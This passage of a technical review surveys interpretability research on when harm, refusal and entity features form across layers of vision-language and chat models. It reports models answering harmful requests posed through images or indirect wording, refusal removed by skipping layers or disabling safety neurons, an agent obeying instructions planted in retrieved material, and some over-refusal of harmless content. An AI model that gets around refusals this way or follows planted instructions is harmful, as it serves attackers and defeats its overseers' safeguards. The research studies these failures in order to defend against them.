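With reasoning, Pixtral 12B's score with images rose from 36% to 48% and overtook its backbone's score. Pixtral Large's gap between image and text scores shrank from 12 points to one, and LLaVA-1.5 13B's gap halved. The image scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also caught up with their text scores. LLaVA-MORE gained five points with images and five with text, so its gap stayed at 18 points. LLaVA-1.5 7B lost a point with images while its backbone gained five. The researchers note that LLaVA-1.5 7B's answers often became less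 structured when it reasoned.

The size of the gains does not match how late each model supposedly recognises the object. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gained 15 points, as much as any model, although the probes had found the object throughout its layers. It may have benefited from reasoning in general, or from being prompted to describe the picture first. The weak results in LLaVA don't refute the hypothesis either, because a model that reasons badly may never write the object's name. When Cohen and colleagues put the name in the question, LLaVA-1.5 7B gained 18 points.

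Reasoning also did not remove the gap that Paraselli and colleagues had found between pictures and names. The gap stayed near 30 points in two models. It narrowed in Gemma 3 12B, but this was because, with reasoning, the model ignored the false statement more often when the question named the entity.

For newer models that reason at length before every answer, the main obstacle seems to be identifying the pictured entity, a problem that the benchmark filtered out. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 12B, on 1,257 questions about pictured entities. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had misidentified the entity. Replacing the picture with the entity's name corrected 84.9% of those errors.

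Their next experiment shows that reasoning helps more when it names a distinctive detail of the picture. They chose pictures that a model identified in some but not all of eight attempts, and added a sentence to one of its failed attempts. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points when they added it before the model's first wrong guess. A general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points.

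Such pictures also reveal a weakness in the earlier filters. A model that names the glacier once may fail to recognise it the next time, when the question is about its country, so some apparent failures of recall could be failures of recognition. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding check, in which a model had to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones. It then separated the remaining wrong answers into those that became correct when the entity was named and those that did not. The models' hidden states before answering only weakly distinguished the two groups, so there is not yet a reliable internal sign that a model knows a fact but cannot recall it from the picture.

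### Large-scale training as a cure

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the good results of Gemma and Qwen to training. Gemma 3 learned from images and text together, and Qwen2.5-VL had more than four trillion tokens of multimodal training after its backbone was complete. They say this taught the models to represent a pictured object early enough for the existing recall mechanism to use it.

The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the models differ from LLaVA in their backbones and vision encoders as well as in the amount of data. More data could also improve recall without making recognition happen earlier. A model trained on many captioned photographs of the Perito Moreno Glacier may have learned to associate the picture directly with Argentina, much as language models can learn shortcuts that skip a bridge entity. This could help explain how Qwen2.5-VL 72B did better with pictures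 than its backbone did with names. Probing one model at several stages of its training would show whether recall improves when recognition moves to lower layers.

A broader survey suggests that the amount of training matters less than its content. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and replaced some words with pictures of the same things. All 42 models tested scored lower on the version with pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. Among open models with published figures, the gap was only 2.8 points smaller with ten times as much training computation. Models trained to reason averaged a gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others, but asking ordinary models to reason did not reliably help.

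Pictures of the written words caused a much smaller loss than pictures of the things, so most of the difficulty was in recognising the things rather than handling image tokens. Hua and colleagues then expanded the training data with text in which pictures replaced some words. This reduced the gap without harming performance on ordinary text. It is a more controlled test of training than comparing Gemma with LLaVA, but they measured only the answers, so the improvement could have come from earlier recognition, better recognition or a more suitable format.

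## Harmful images recognised after the layers that trigger refusal

A vision-language model that refuses to discuss something harmful presented in text will often describe it or help with it when it appears in a picture. Late formation would explain this if refusals arise in a limited group of layers, called safety layers, and the picture's harmful content is represented only in later layers. Alternatively, the picture's hidden states may never take the form that triggers refusal, in any layer. Many fixes would work in either case, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

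### Refusals of text and of pictures

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the gap using 20,531 pictures of weapons, blood, pornography, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes, each captioned by a model. They asked three vision-language models to describe the toxic content of either the picture or its caption, and also gave the captions to each model's text-only backbone. The table shows how often the models avoided a toxic response, as a percentage averaged over seven categories.

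| Model | Backbone, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

The two caption columns are almost equal, so learning to process images did not remove the defences against harmful text. A low score isn't always a safety failure, since describing a photograph of a cigarette does no obvious harm, but the difference between the scores for captions and pictures still needs an explanation.

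### Locating the safety layers

Xu and colleagues looked for the safety layers using toxic text that the models had successfully refused. They told the model to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." to toxic input and applied the logit lens at the last position. If P_j(x) is the probability that the lens gives to token x after layer j, the change that this layer makes is

D_j(x) = log(P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x))

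For each example, they found the first layer at which a word such as "sorry" gained more than any other token in the vocabulary. They defined the safety layers as the range from the lowest to the highest of these layers.

Attention from the last position to the toxic words peaked in the same range of layers. Blocking attention to those words, five layers at a time, weakened the defences most in this range. This is good evidence that the models need to attend to the toxic words in these layers to refuse. But the results don't show when the models recognise harm, because the logit lens shows only when a refusal starts to turn into words.

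Xu and colleagues then averaged the hidden states of each picture and of its caption and compared the two averages at each layer. In the safety layers, the cosine similarity between the averages was well below the value for the same pairs in CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. They concluded that the picture's states are too poorly aligned with language for the safety layers to assess them. The comparison with CLIP adds little support for this conclusion, because cosine similarities in different networks have no common scale.

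An intervention provides better evidence. If I_j(k) is the hidden state of image token k after layer j, and T_j holds the hidden states of the caption's tokens at that layer, they replaced each image state with

I_j(k) + mean(T_j)

Doing this in five layers at a time made the models refuse toxic pictures much more often, especially when the five were safety layers. So the safety response can work on an input that contains a picture if the right information reaches it. But the caption's state supplies that information as text, which would help whether the picture's own state was late, in the wrong form or missing the harmful detail, so the result doesn't show which of these was the problem. Adding a toxic caption's state to a harmless picture would show how much the refusal depends on the picture.

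### Training images to resemble their captions

Xu and colleagues' remedy, text-guided alignment, changes how a model learns to process images. For each training image, one model writes a caption and another retrieves a related text from a large collection. The model in training receives the retrieved text, the image and an instruction. Besides the usual loss for predicting the response, training minimises

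L = Σ_j [−cos(I_j, C_j) + log(1 + exp(cos(R_j, C_j) − cos(I_j, C_j)))]

where I_j, C_j and R_j are the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text after layer j. The first term pulls the image's state towards the caption's. The second penalises the model when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, so that the image's state doesn't merely copy the retrieved text.

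With a Mistral 7B backbone, the trained model avoided toxic responses to about 21% of the pictures, with rates from 9% for blood to 31% for guns. LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone, did so for only 0.9% of the pictures. The trained model's rate on pictures was roughly two-thirds of LLaVA-1.6's rate on captions. Its results on four general benchmarks were similar to those of comparable models. Giving the backbone more safety training on text was much less effective, and the resulting vision-language model avoided toxic responses to only 3–11% of the pictures, depending on the category.

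Retrieved text may account for some of these gains, because the retrieval collection included 5,000 toxic texts that could have prompted refusals. Even without retrieved text, the trained model was safer than LLaVA-1.5, so retrieval can't explain the whole improvement. The test also rewards excessive caution. In one example presented as a success, the model refused to describe a man sipping beer.

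The training loss applies to every layer, so it could make information about the picture appear earlier, change its form, or both. Its success is evidence that poor alignment causes the failures, but not specifically that alignment comes too late.

### Feeding later understanding back

In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen-VL 7B and argued that these models assess safety before they have fully understood the input.

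To find the safety layers, they switched off one attention head at a time while a model processed 100 harmful inputs it had refused. They measured how far this rotated the main direction of the hidden states in the final layer, then excluded heads that also mattered for 100 harmless inputs. The remaining heads were mostly in early layers. Switching off the top five made the models answer many requests they had previously refused, raising the share answered by an average of 47 percentage points. These heads therefore matter for refusal, but early heads also supply information to all later layers, so switching off five other early heads would test whether these ones have a specific role in safety.

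Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states at the last position in two dimensions. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs were mixed together in early layers, separated around layer 15, and mixed again near the output. The researchers took layer 15 as the point of understanding in MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA, and layer 18 in Qwen-VL. But the harmful and harmless inputs came from different collections, so part of the separation could reflect the style of the pictures or questions.

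Their method feeds the later state back into the nearest safety layer below it, from layer 15 to 13 or from layer 18 to 17. At each position, they replace the lower state h_s with its projection onto the higher state h_f:

h_s ← ((h_s · h_f) / (h_f · h_f)) h_f

The new state points along the same line as the higher one, and its length depends on how much of the lower state lay in that direction. The model then runs its remaining layers, and a linear probe trained on 330 examples classifies the input from the scores for the first output token. If the probe classifies the input as harmful, the system rejects it.

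The next table gives results before and after adding this system. The first three columns show the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, and the last three show accuracy on harmless questions.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard | FigStep | MM-Vet | COCO-VQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 98.9 → 1.3 | 93.4 → 9.9 | 99.4 → 0 | 19.7 → 17.2 | 76.4 → 76.4 | 59.8 → 59.6 |
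| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97.9 → 0.6 | 93.4 → 5.3 | 95.2 → 0 | 21.1 → 20.3 | 74.4 → 74.1 | 75.3 → 75.3 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 91.5 → 0.1 | 61.9 → 5.8 | 94.0 → 0 | 29.8 → 28.2 | 79.8 → 79.8 | 76.1 → 76.1 |

The system reduces usefulness only slightly, except on MM-Vet, a varied test of visual skills, where it wrongly rejected 13% of harmless questions for MiniGPT-v2, 4% for LLaVA and 5% for Qwen-VL. These rejections account for the entire loss of accuracy, so the reported scores show no effect of the projection on the answers themselves. For example, MiniGPT-v2's original score of 19.72 multiplied by the 87% of questions accepted gives the reported 17.16.

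Much of the safety gain comes from the probe. Without the projection, a probe trained on the same examples detected 97–99.8% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench and 95–100% of those in FigStep. The projection helped more on VLGuard, where it raised LLaVA's detection rate from 59% to 94%. It also raised MiniGPT-v2's accuracy in distinguishing harmful from harmless VLGuard inputs of similar structure from 71% to 93%. Because these inputs all come from VLGuard, differences between collections can't fully explain that improvement.

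The choice of layers partly tests the role of timing. Projecting LLaVA's layer 15 state forward into layer 17 can't supply any later understanding, but when Wang and colleagues did this, the probe still detected 92% of harmful VLGuard inputs. It also wrongly rejected 29% of the harmless MM-Vet questions, compared with 4% when they projected into layer 13. In Qwen-VL, layer 7 is far below the supposed point of understanding, yet projecting it into layer 5 detected as much of VLGuard as projecting layer 18 into layer 17, again with many more false alarms. Later states seem to improve the balance between detection and false alarms, but states without later understanding can produce most of the detections.

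All these figures measure a trained classifier, so they don't show whether earlier understanding would make the model itself refuse. The short distance between the layers is also hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Feeding a state into layer 13 doesn't affect safety heads in earlier layers, and most of the heads Wang and colleagues identified were in early layers.

### A refusal signal that peaks later

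In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured a delay more directly. They compiled a list of words associated with refusal, applied the logit lens at the last position, and calculated how closely each layer's scores matched that list. For indirect requests designed to avoid refusal, the match was weaker and peaked in later layers than for direct requests. It peaked later still when the indirect request came with a generated image. Harmful answers were more common when the peak came later.

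When an image accompanied an indirectly worded request, the refusal signal appeared late, as the late-formation explanation predicts. But the signal was also weaker, and that alone could let a request through. Direct requests produced a strong refusal signal throughout the network even with an image, so an image doesn't always delay refusal. Some of the delay seems to come from the indirect wording.

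The study also identified different safety layers. In LLaVA-1.6 7B, the layers most sensitive to harmful input were 16 to 29, mostly in the upper half of the network. If refusal depends on those layers, a model that recognises a harmful picture at layer 15 does so early enough to trigger refusal. The results may disagree because the methods define safety layers differently, either by the effect of switching off heads or by the appearance of refusal words.

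*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested one safety intervention at different depths and also found no point after which it abruptly became less effective. Attacks on LLaVA-OneVision succeeded 26.8% of the time with the intervention in early layers, 21.7% in middle layers and 23.8% in late layers. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 12.1%, 11.5% and 13.8%, in the same order.

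### Changing the form without changing the timing

An experiment has to vary timing and form separately to distinguish the two explanations. If timing is the problem, copying the model's own late image states into a layer before the safety layers should restore refusal, even if the copied states stay frozen and there is no external classifier. If form is the problem, an adjustment that carries no information about the particular picture should be enough to restore refusal.

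Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, made such an adjustment. They first compared the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests at the last position in Llama 3.2 11B Vision. With text alone, the states began to diverge around layer 9 and differed most near layer 20. With harmful pictures and harmless wording, they did not clearly diverge in those layers.

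They then trained 300 extra input vectors, the same for every request, and placed them between the image and the question, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 24.8% to 81.9%, with large gains on kinds of harm absent from the training examples. False refusals rose only from 0.25% to 0.5%, and the MM-Vet score fell from 51.3 to 50.7. The training examples included harmless pictures paired with wording similar to that of the harmful requests. Vectors trained without such pairs made the model refuse more than 90% of them, which suggests that those vectors triggered refusals based on the wording.

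This experiment best separates form from timing. The extra vectors contain nothing about the individual picture, and because they come after the image, they can't alter its hidden states in any layer. Yet with the vectors added, harmful inputs changed much more than harmless ones, and the difference grew in roughly layers 9 to 20, the same range as for text. Information about the harm must already have been available early enough for those layers to use.

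The vectors may have reactivated the original safety mechanism, or they may have created a new route to refusal through the same layers. Switching off the safety layers for text would test this. Both explanations require the picture's harmful content to be available in time, so lateness can't be the main reason this model failed to refuse in the cases the vectors corrected.

The difference in form may be a difference of position in hidden-state space. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that inputs with an image occupy a different region from pure text, even if the image is blank or random noise. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger gap between image and text vectors tend to respond less safely, and traces the gap to pretraining.

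*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) removed part of this difference. It measured hidden states along a refusal direction derived from text, which separates requests that a model refuses from those it answers. Safe and unsafe images both scored high. When the researchers subtracted a component common to images, unsafe images moved towards the refused text and safe ones towards the answered text. The subtraction took place within one layer and added no information about individual images, so the hidden states must already have differed between safe and unsafe images, though a shift shared by all images had obscured this.

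### Evidence from newer models

Many newer models refuse harmful pictures far more often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten models pictures related to harmful activities and asked for the steps involved, using the same neutral wording each time. They also searched each model for safety neurons, individual values inside a layer that raise the probability of refusal. Using harmful text, they found 48 to 130 per model. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models and the change in percentage points after the researchers disabled the neurons found using text.

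| Model | Harmful text, no picture | Harmful picture, neutral question | Change for pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | −32.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B Thinking | 98.5% | 50.8% | −9.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | −26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.8% | 88.7% | −25.6 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 90.9% | 55.4% | −24.3 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | +0.2 |

Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful pictures by an average of about 20 points across all ten models. Pictures can therefore trigger refusal partly through the same neurons as text, and early enough to affect the answer. The same search using pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect on responses to new pictures. Some of the text neurons may control the usual phrasing of a refusal more than the decision to refuse, in which case the shared pathway would be weaker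 evidence of how the models recognise harm.

A refusal also doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) therefore scores recognition and refusal separately, so a model that declines without showing awareness of the hazard doesn't count as having understood it. Separate scores matter because even a harmless image can change whether a model refuses.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to written requests, 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless. If H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, they calculated

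d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The first measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, and the second, c, measures how readily it refuses overall. The blank image clearly changed c in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven more permissive. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1% for Qwen3-VL 2B, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3% for one version of LLaVA-1.5.

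A blank image contains no harm for the model to recognise late, so something else must cause these changes. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the researchers measured the average change the image made to the hidden state at the last input position after layer 18. Adding this change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect. This fits the idea of a common shift, but the shift increases refusal in this model. Explaining the older models' failures requires a shift that reduces it.

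Another experiment tested how deep into the network the model still uses the image. Blocking attention to the image in any third of the first 27 layers lowered refusals by 10 to 15 points, but blocking it in the last nine of the 36 layers had no clear effect. If the model extracts harmful content across those same 27 layers, an image's meaning could form well past the middle of the network and still influence refusal.

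Safety-relevant information may be available before the backbone. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that changing hidden states in early layers of the vision encoder can strongly increase or decrease refusal. This shows that intervening in those layers can control refusal, but not that the model normally recognises harm so early.

*V-DEAL* (2026) found that harmful video moves hidden states towards refusal, though usually less than harmful text does. Training can strengthen this movement. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning moved the states for harmful requests about images towards the refusal region in the middle and upper layers of two models, while the states for harmless requests stayed near the region associated with compliance.

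## When a safety-relevant feature in text can still change the answer

A model receives a written request as ordinary tokens, so it doesn't have to translate a picture first. The routing rule still limits how the model can use what it works out about the text, such as "this request is harmful" or "this claim is false". Hidden states often represent such a feature as a direction, and states further along it represent the feature more strongly. A separate program can read the feature in any layer, but the feature can affect the model's own answer only through later computation.

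### An invented 40-layer model

Chat software surrounds each request with fixed tokens, the chat template, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The last template token is the final position of the input, so the model produces the first word of its answer there.

Suppose a chat model has 40 layers, and a "harmful" feature forms at the last token of a request, position *r*, after layer 28. Whether the model refuses depends on attention heads at the template tokens, which read from the request in layers 12 to 20. Even the heads in layer 20 read h(r, 19), which doesn't yet contain the feature, so nothing triggers a refusal and the answer begins with "Sure".

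A monitor that applies a probe to h(r, 28) would flag the request before the model wrote its first word, but the feature would not affect that word.

A model may stop partway through an answer if, say, the third sentence names the dangerous purpose outright. The model processes those words as new input, starting from the first layer, and "harmful" might form there after layer 9. Attention heads in layers 12 to 20 at later positions can then read it. A longer answer alone doesn't make the feature available to these heads, because at every new position they read the request's states from layers 11 to 19, which still lack it.

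A safety-relevant feature that forms at layer 28 could still change the answer if it formed at the last template token. No other position would have to read it, so layers 29 to 40 could turn it into a refusal if they had learned to do so in training.

The limits in this example follow from the routing rule, but only experiments can show where the "harmful" feature forms in a real model and which layers determine whether the model refuses.

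### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the template

Chat models refuse harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the request. For this reason, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last template token. The informative cases are harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last request token, the states group by whether the request is harmful, so accepted harmful requests lie near refused harmful ones. At the last template token, they group by whether the model refused.

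Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the template token may also represent harmfulness and that the model may have misjudged the request. To test this, they asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Either push could make the model refuse the request itself. The two directions therefore have different effects, and a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

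That failure need not involve any delay. The most direct evidence that it often doesn't comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), who examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. The training data were harmless, such as general instructions and maths problems, but in 84 versions the share of harmful requests the model complied with was at least 10 percentage points higher than in the original model.

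The researchers trained a probe for harmfulness at each layer of the original models, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They calculated

retention = s(fine-tuned) / s(original)

Here s is the gap between the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. A retention of 1 means the old probe separates the two groups as well as before. The table gives medians, except the 3%, which is a maximum.

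| | Last token of request | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests missed where refusal weakened | at most 3% | 39% |

Retention at the request stayed near 1 in every layer, so fine-tuning had not moved the feature to later layers. The change was at the template token, where the two groups of models diverged between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. Some of that change was general, because a probe for the length of the request also lost accuracy there. But the harmfulness probe lost much more accuracy in models whose refusal weakened, and the requests that a model complied with had shifted furthest. A monitor would therefore do better to read the feature at the request than at the template token.

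### Recognition comes early, refusal needs more layers

Experiments that remove computation also show that recognising harm is separate from refusing. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested FlexiDepth, a version of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B Instruct that skips some of layers 17 to 32 to save time. In one test, it gave harmful answers to 41.7% of requests, compared with 8.3% for the full model. Running all the layers while the model read the prompt lowered the rate to 9.6%. Running them only while it wrote the answer lowered the rate to 36.4%, so most of the increase in harmful answers came from skipping layers while reading the prompt.

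A probe at layer 16, below all the skipped layers, already detected harm with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 classified them as harmful.

Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time while the model processed the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or 20 cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut them only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. These results suggest a critical window that closes soon after layer 20, but restoring a layer that the model rarely skipped would also have little effect. The routing rule partly explains the result for layer 32, which has no layer above it.

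When the model already refused a prompt, skipping a single later layer rarely changed the outcome. It turned six refusals into answers that both automatic judges rated harmful, and left 170 others unchanged.

A similar gap appears in models that run the same block of layers several times. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested Ouro 1.4B Thinking, which normally makes four passes through its layers. A probe detected harmful requests with a score of 0.967 after one pass and 0.986 after four. But when the model stopped after two passes, it helped with 20.5% of harmful requests instead of 3.8%, while its accuracy on maths problems fell only from 77.5% to 69.2%.

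Here the model recognizes harm early enough, but the refusal signal doesn't have enough layers to take effect. Adding a refusal direction to the hidden states after one pass partly restored the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Safety training at randomly chosen depths also helped, so the model needed extra passes at least partly because of how it had learned to refuse.

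None of these experiments reproduces the invented model, in which harm becomes readable only after the layers that determine whether it refuses. Their requests were mostly easy to recognise. A delay is more likely with disguised requests, and Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaked in later layers for indirect requests.

### Harm that the model recognises while writing

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a request that disguised its dangerous topic. The model wrote the name of the topic, began to give harmful information, and then refused at the start of the next sentence.

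To find out why the model did not refuse immediately, researchers approximated its MLPs with a network of more interpretable features and traced which features contributed to each word. Each part of the topic's name had separately raised the probability of the right output, but the parts had not combined into a representation of the topic. The model therefore had no representation of the dangerous topic that could trigger a refusal until it had written the name in its answer.

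Even then, the model did not refuse immediately. At the name, two features related to harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their strength for an undisguised version of the request. The model had apparently not connected the topic with the user's request for instructions. It made this connection after restating the request in its own words, when features for the dangerous request reached roughly 80% of their normal strength.

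Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by activating one of those features earlier, at the topic's name. When they set it to ten times the strength it reached later, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the topic in general did not make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength they tried. This is good evidence that the model did not refuse at first because it had not yet formed the combined idea, and that supplying the idea sooner can change the answer.

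The case matches only the second half of the invented example, where written words go back through the network. The researchers did not find the harmful idea in a high layer at the end of the prompt, and their account suggests that it had not formed there at all. The delay was measured in words of text, and only the architecture connects it with the limits on layers. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it can't directly explain why a feature stayed inactive or why attention went where it did.

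After the combined idea had formed, the model still tended to finish what it had begun, which competed with refusing. Just after it restated the request, the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. Later, features that mark a new sentence helped start the refusal.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly in the first few tokens of its answer. Even models without such training gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers started the answer with a refusal. A harm feature that forms too late to affect the first word therefore has to change the answer later, where safety training has had less influence.

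In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined more cases for signs that models detect harm while writing an answer. They derived one pair of directions for harm and refusal from the prompt and another from the first 32 tokens of answers. Successful attacks weakened activation along at least one of the prompt directions. In two of the three kinds of attack they tested, both answer directions then became strongly active, but the model continued its answer. They conclude that the refusal signal comes too late to redirect the answer.

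The measurements show that the model kept answering while the signal was present, but not that the same signal would have changed the answer a few words earlier. The harm direction measured in the answer also comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text, so it may partly reflect the content of the words rather than a judgement about them. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, at both the prompt and the answer, which cut the average success of attacks to less than a quarter in two models. The training also included ordinary examples of refusal, so the gain can't be attributed to linking the two directions alone.

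### Accurate probes for features that do nothing

The difference between the information a probe can detect and the information a model uses also matters to safety teams. A probe that detects harmfulness almost perfectly at layer 35 may be a good monitor even if the model's refusals don't depend on that layer.

A probe can detect a feature before the model has learned to act on it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can detect harmfulness in base models, which have not been through instruction training. The MLPs in instruction-tuned models push more strongly and more specifically towards refusal than those in base models.

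Refusal may also depend on only part of what a probe can read. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a probe for moral content was perfectly accurate at all 25 training stages examined in OLMo-3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped progressively larger parts of the moral representation between matched requests. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgements more, but they changed its refusals no more than a single harm direction did. The sample was 42 pairs from one model, and Llama 3.1 8B seemed to base refusal on broader moral content.

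*Decodability is Not Causality* measured this effect in Gemma 2 9B for claims that are true or false. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Switching off an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%.

Another negative result provides much weaker evidence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) could read the truth perfectly from hidden states, but found that pushing them along the direction used to read it had no consistent effect on the model's answers. The model answered falsely every time before the intervention, so the test could detect only an increase in truthful answers. The pushes were also small, at most 8.6% of the typical length of a hidden state.

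The layer where a probe reads a feature best can also be too early for intervention. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama 3.3 70B hold conversations with partners whose expertise it had to infer. A probe identified the partner's level most accurately at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy. Adding the difference between two levels of expertise to the state at that layer had almost no effect on the last layer, while adding it at layer 36 transferred 86% of the difference.

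Part of this rise is expected, because a change made at a higher layer has fewer layers in which to fade. The researchers also made the change only at the position where the model was about to reply. If higher layers read the partner's expertise again from the earlier conversation, they could overwrite a change made at layer 8. The experiment used 28 synthetic conversations, so it shows that the two depths can differ but doesn't estimate how often they do.

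Researchers can reduce the problem by limiting a probe to directions that affect later computation. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), this lowered the probes' median accuracy only slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%, and made their directions much better at changing the model's output, especially in early and middle layers.

### Choosing a layer for steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Researchers often choose the layer where the direction classifies best. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), for example, steers in every layer where the direction classifies well enough to pass a threshold. This rule can select layers where steering has no useful effect.

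Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, compared the two depths directly. They used cases in which Qwen3 14B, acting through software tools, had obeyed an instruction that someone else had planted in the material it retrieved. They found a direction u that separates hidden states with and without such an instruction. While the model generated its next action, they changed the state z at one layer:

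z ← z − α(z · u − μ)u

The number μ is the average of z · u in clean runs. Setting α to 1 moves the state along u to that average, and setting it to 2 moves the state past the average to the same distance on the other side. The intervention succeeded if the model dropped the planted action and continued with the user's task.

The separation along u grew from 0.3 at 20% of the network's depth to 160 at 90%. Some of this growth occurs because hidden states get longer with depth, but a researcher who chose a layer by its separation would still pick a late one. But steering worked best in the middle layers. With α = 2, it succeeded in 68% of 37 cases at half depth, 2% at 80% depth and 4% at 90%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has already chosen its action by these later layers.

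The steering was applied at the position being generated, so this failure doesn't show that other positions had stopped reading the feature. Too few remaining layers would explain it equally well. The direction also mainly indicates that an instruction is present, since it flagged 98% of harmless planted instructions. The result may therefore not carry over to a feature for harm itself.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found the same mismatch for emotions in models that handle text, images and sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering at the layer where the probe worked best did no better than steering in a random direction, while steering several layers at 50–75% depth had an effect about 26 times as strong. The comparison changes the number of layers as well as their depth, so the whole difference can't be attributed to depth.

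Refusal in a small model is a counterexample. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured both quantities in Llama 3.2 1B, and they rose together, with a correlation of 0.945. The recommended layer was 13 of 16. This is consistent with the routing rule if the push reaches the position that produces the answer. A refusal direction is also closer to the output than a judgement about harm, so it may need fewer layers to take effect.

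The deadline is stricter at earlier positions, because steering there can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that steering image tokens stopped working in deeper layers, much as word swaps did in text in experiments by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz and by Agarwal. The architecture implies that a harmfulness feature at the end of a request has a similar deadline, but these experiments tested other kinds of content and don't show at which layer it falls.

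Steering as early as possible can also fail. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that the effect of steering at one layer disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of steering across a range of layers lasted to the output. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 2 27B resisted steering more often at 48% of its depth than at 74%, and suggests that earlier changes leave the model more layers to correct them.

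A monitor that acts on the text does not need to choose a layer. When Wang and colleagues' system detects a planted instruction, it adds a written warning, which the model processes from the first layer. The warning succeeded in 52% of cases in Qwen3 14B, less often than steering at the best layer. This approach depends on the model understanding the warning, however. In one test with Qwen3 8B, a warning that quoted the planted text raised the attack's success rate from 23% to 29%.

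## Giving late information a second pass

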